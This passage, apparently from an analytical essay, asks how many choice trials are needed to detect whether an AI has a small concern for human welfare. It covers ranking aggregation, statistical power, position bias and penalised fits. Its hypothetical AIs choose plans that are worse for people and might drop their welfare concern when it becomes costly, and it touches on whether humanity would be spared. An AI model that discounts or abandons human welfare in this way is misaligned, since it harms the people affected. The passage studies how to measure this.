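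Kemeny's rule reverses only one of the two welfare preferences, but it doesn't determine which. The order 2, 3, 1 reverses the preference for 1 over 2, and the order 3, 1, 2 reverses the preference for 2 over 3. Each overrides a margin of 0.20, so they tie. The tie-break determines whether an AI that followed the resulting order would choose, from the full menu, plan 2 or plan 3, which is the worst for people.

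Adding a fourth plan that is even better for the main goal and even worse for people breaks the tie. Suppose the AI chooses plan 3 over plan 4 60% of the time, and plan 4 over both plan 1 and plan 2 95% of the time. Reversing the preference for plan 2 over plan 3 now breaks every cycle, so the Kemeny ranking is 3, 4, 1, 2. This ranking keeps two of the three welfare preferences, and an AI that follows it chooses plan 3 instead of plan 4. The Bradley–Terry ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1, which reverses all three.

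Yudkowsky notes that Arnault would run out of money before he had made three billion gifts of $77. An AI that ignored small losses to its main goal might run into the same problem. It might grant any single request that used no more energy than the sunlight reaching Earth, but about 2.2 billion such requests would use up the Sun's whole output, and the AI would refuse to grant them all. It would then have to revise its rule. If it gave welfare a fixed weight, it could still grant the requests that mattered most. It would also be consistent if it counted every small loss to its main goal and gave welfare no weight, but it would then have lost its concern for welfare. There is little evidence about which revision an AI would make.

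A concern for human welfare that only breaks exact ties would also be consistent, but it would be nearly useless to people, because the AI wouldn't give up even a billionth of the Sun's output for them.

### How many trials would it take to find the concern?

With a welfare weight of 0.1, an AI that compares two plans with equal main-goal value and one unit of difference in welfare chooses the better one for people 52.5% of the time. After n trials, the standard error of a choice probability near one half is about 0.5/√n. For 0.525 to be two standard errors from one half,

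2 × 0.5/√n = 0.025, so n = 1,600.

Even then, the observed share would fall below the two-standard-error mark about half the time. An experimenter would need about 3,200 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the concern.

Mazeika and colleagues usually ran 20 trials per pair. With that many trials, this AI would have only about a 50% chance of choosing the more humane plan more often, a 33% chance of choosing the other plan more often, and about a 17% chance of a tie.

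If welfare has the same weight everywhere, 20 trials on each of 80 suitable pairs provide as much information about that weight as 1,600 trials on one pair. Larger differences in welfare require fewer trials, and doubling the difference cuts the number needed to roughly a quarter. A difference of ten units raises the choice probability to 73%, which is two standard errors from one half with fewer than 20 trials.

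Varying the size of the difference in welfare would also help distinguish the two kinds of concern. A weighted term has more influence when more welfare is at stake. Under the simple threshold rule above, the AI would choose the plan that was better for people 60% of the time, whether the difference was one unit or thirty.

Most pairs provide very little information about a small weight. A trial on a pair with choice probability p provides information in proportion to p(1 − p), so the number of trials needed is about 400 divided by that product. If the plans differ by one unit of the main goal, the AI chooses the better one for that goal about 99.3% of the time, and detecting the effect of one unit of welfare would take some 60,000 trials. A strong position bias also increases the number of trials needed. If being listed first adds 3 to a plan's log-odds, the number for otherwise evenly matched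 plans rises from 1,600 to nearly 9,000, even when each plan comes first half the time. A model that always picks the same letter could therefore still have a small concern for people.

Wang and colleagues applied pooling to real models. They labelled 514 questions on 15 features and estimated how much each feature affected a model's choice of which question to answer, measured in Elo points, the chess-rating scale on which 400 points means odds of ten to one. Across all 20 models, a high risk of harm lowered a question's score by 120 points, so a model would choose the riskier of two otherwise similar questions about a third of the time. A welfare weight of 0.1 corresponds to only 17 points per unit. In the main set of question pairs, the standard errors for position bias ranged from 17 to 34 points, and the bias was larger than 17 points for 19 of the 20 models.

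Labels are another source of error. Wang and colleagues had each model label the questions, then compared the effects found with those labels to the effects found with labels that most models agreed on. The two sets of effects correlated at 0.64. Welfare would be at least as hard to label as the risk of harm. A positive weight on the experimenter's label also wouldn't show that people would accept the AI's idea of welfare.

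### Shrinking small weights or setting them to zero

The penalty a statistician adds to a fit can determine whether a small concern appears in the result. Wang and colleagues fitted their Bradley–Terry scores with the ridge penalty, which grows with the square of a weight. The lasso penalty, another common choice, grows with the weight's absolute size.

Suppose the unpenalised estimate of a weight is b, and the data contain an amount of information I about it. For n nearly even trials with one unit of difference, I is n/4. Near its peak, the log-likelihood falls by about (I/2) × (weight − b)². Subtracting a ridge penalty of (λ/2) × weight² and maximising gives

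ridge weight = b × I/(I + λ).

For a positive b, subtracting a lasso penalty of λ × |weight| gives

lasso weight = b − λ/I, or zero if that is negative.

When the data are equally informative about each weight, ridge therefore shrinks every weight by the same proportion, while lasso subtracts the same amount from each. If λ = 5, I = 50, and welfare and the main goal vary independently across the pairs, ridge reduces the main-goal weight from 5 to 4.55 and the welfare weight from 0.1 to 0.091, so the main goal still counts 50 times as much as welfare. Lasso reduces the main-goal weight to 4.9 and the welfare weight to zero.

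More trials weaken both penalties. If the unpenalised estimate for welfare is exactly 0.1 and λ stays at 5, the results are:

| Trials | Ridge weight | Lasso weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 1,600 | 0.099 | 0.088 |

Lasso is useful for finding the few considerations that explain most of an AI's choices, but it is a poor way to check for a slight concern, because a zero may mean only that the experimenter ran too few trials. Ridge almost never returns an exact zero, even for a consideration that the AI ignores, because the unpenalised estimate is rarely exactly zero. With either method, the experimenter needs the standard error to know how large a concern the data could have missed.

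Christiano's argument could work with a very small concern for human welfare. In the sunlight example, a welfare weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ would be enough to make sparing humanity worthwhile. Detecting that weight from pairs that differ by one unit of welfare would take roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ trials, so choice data of this kind could not in practice rule it out.
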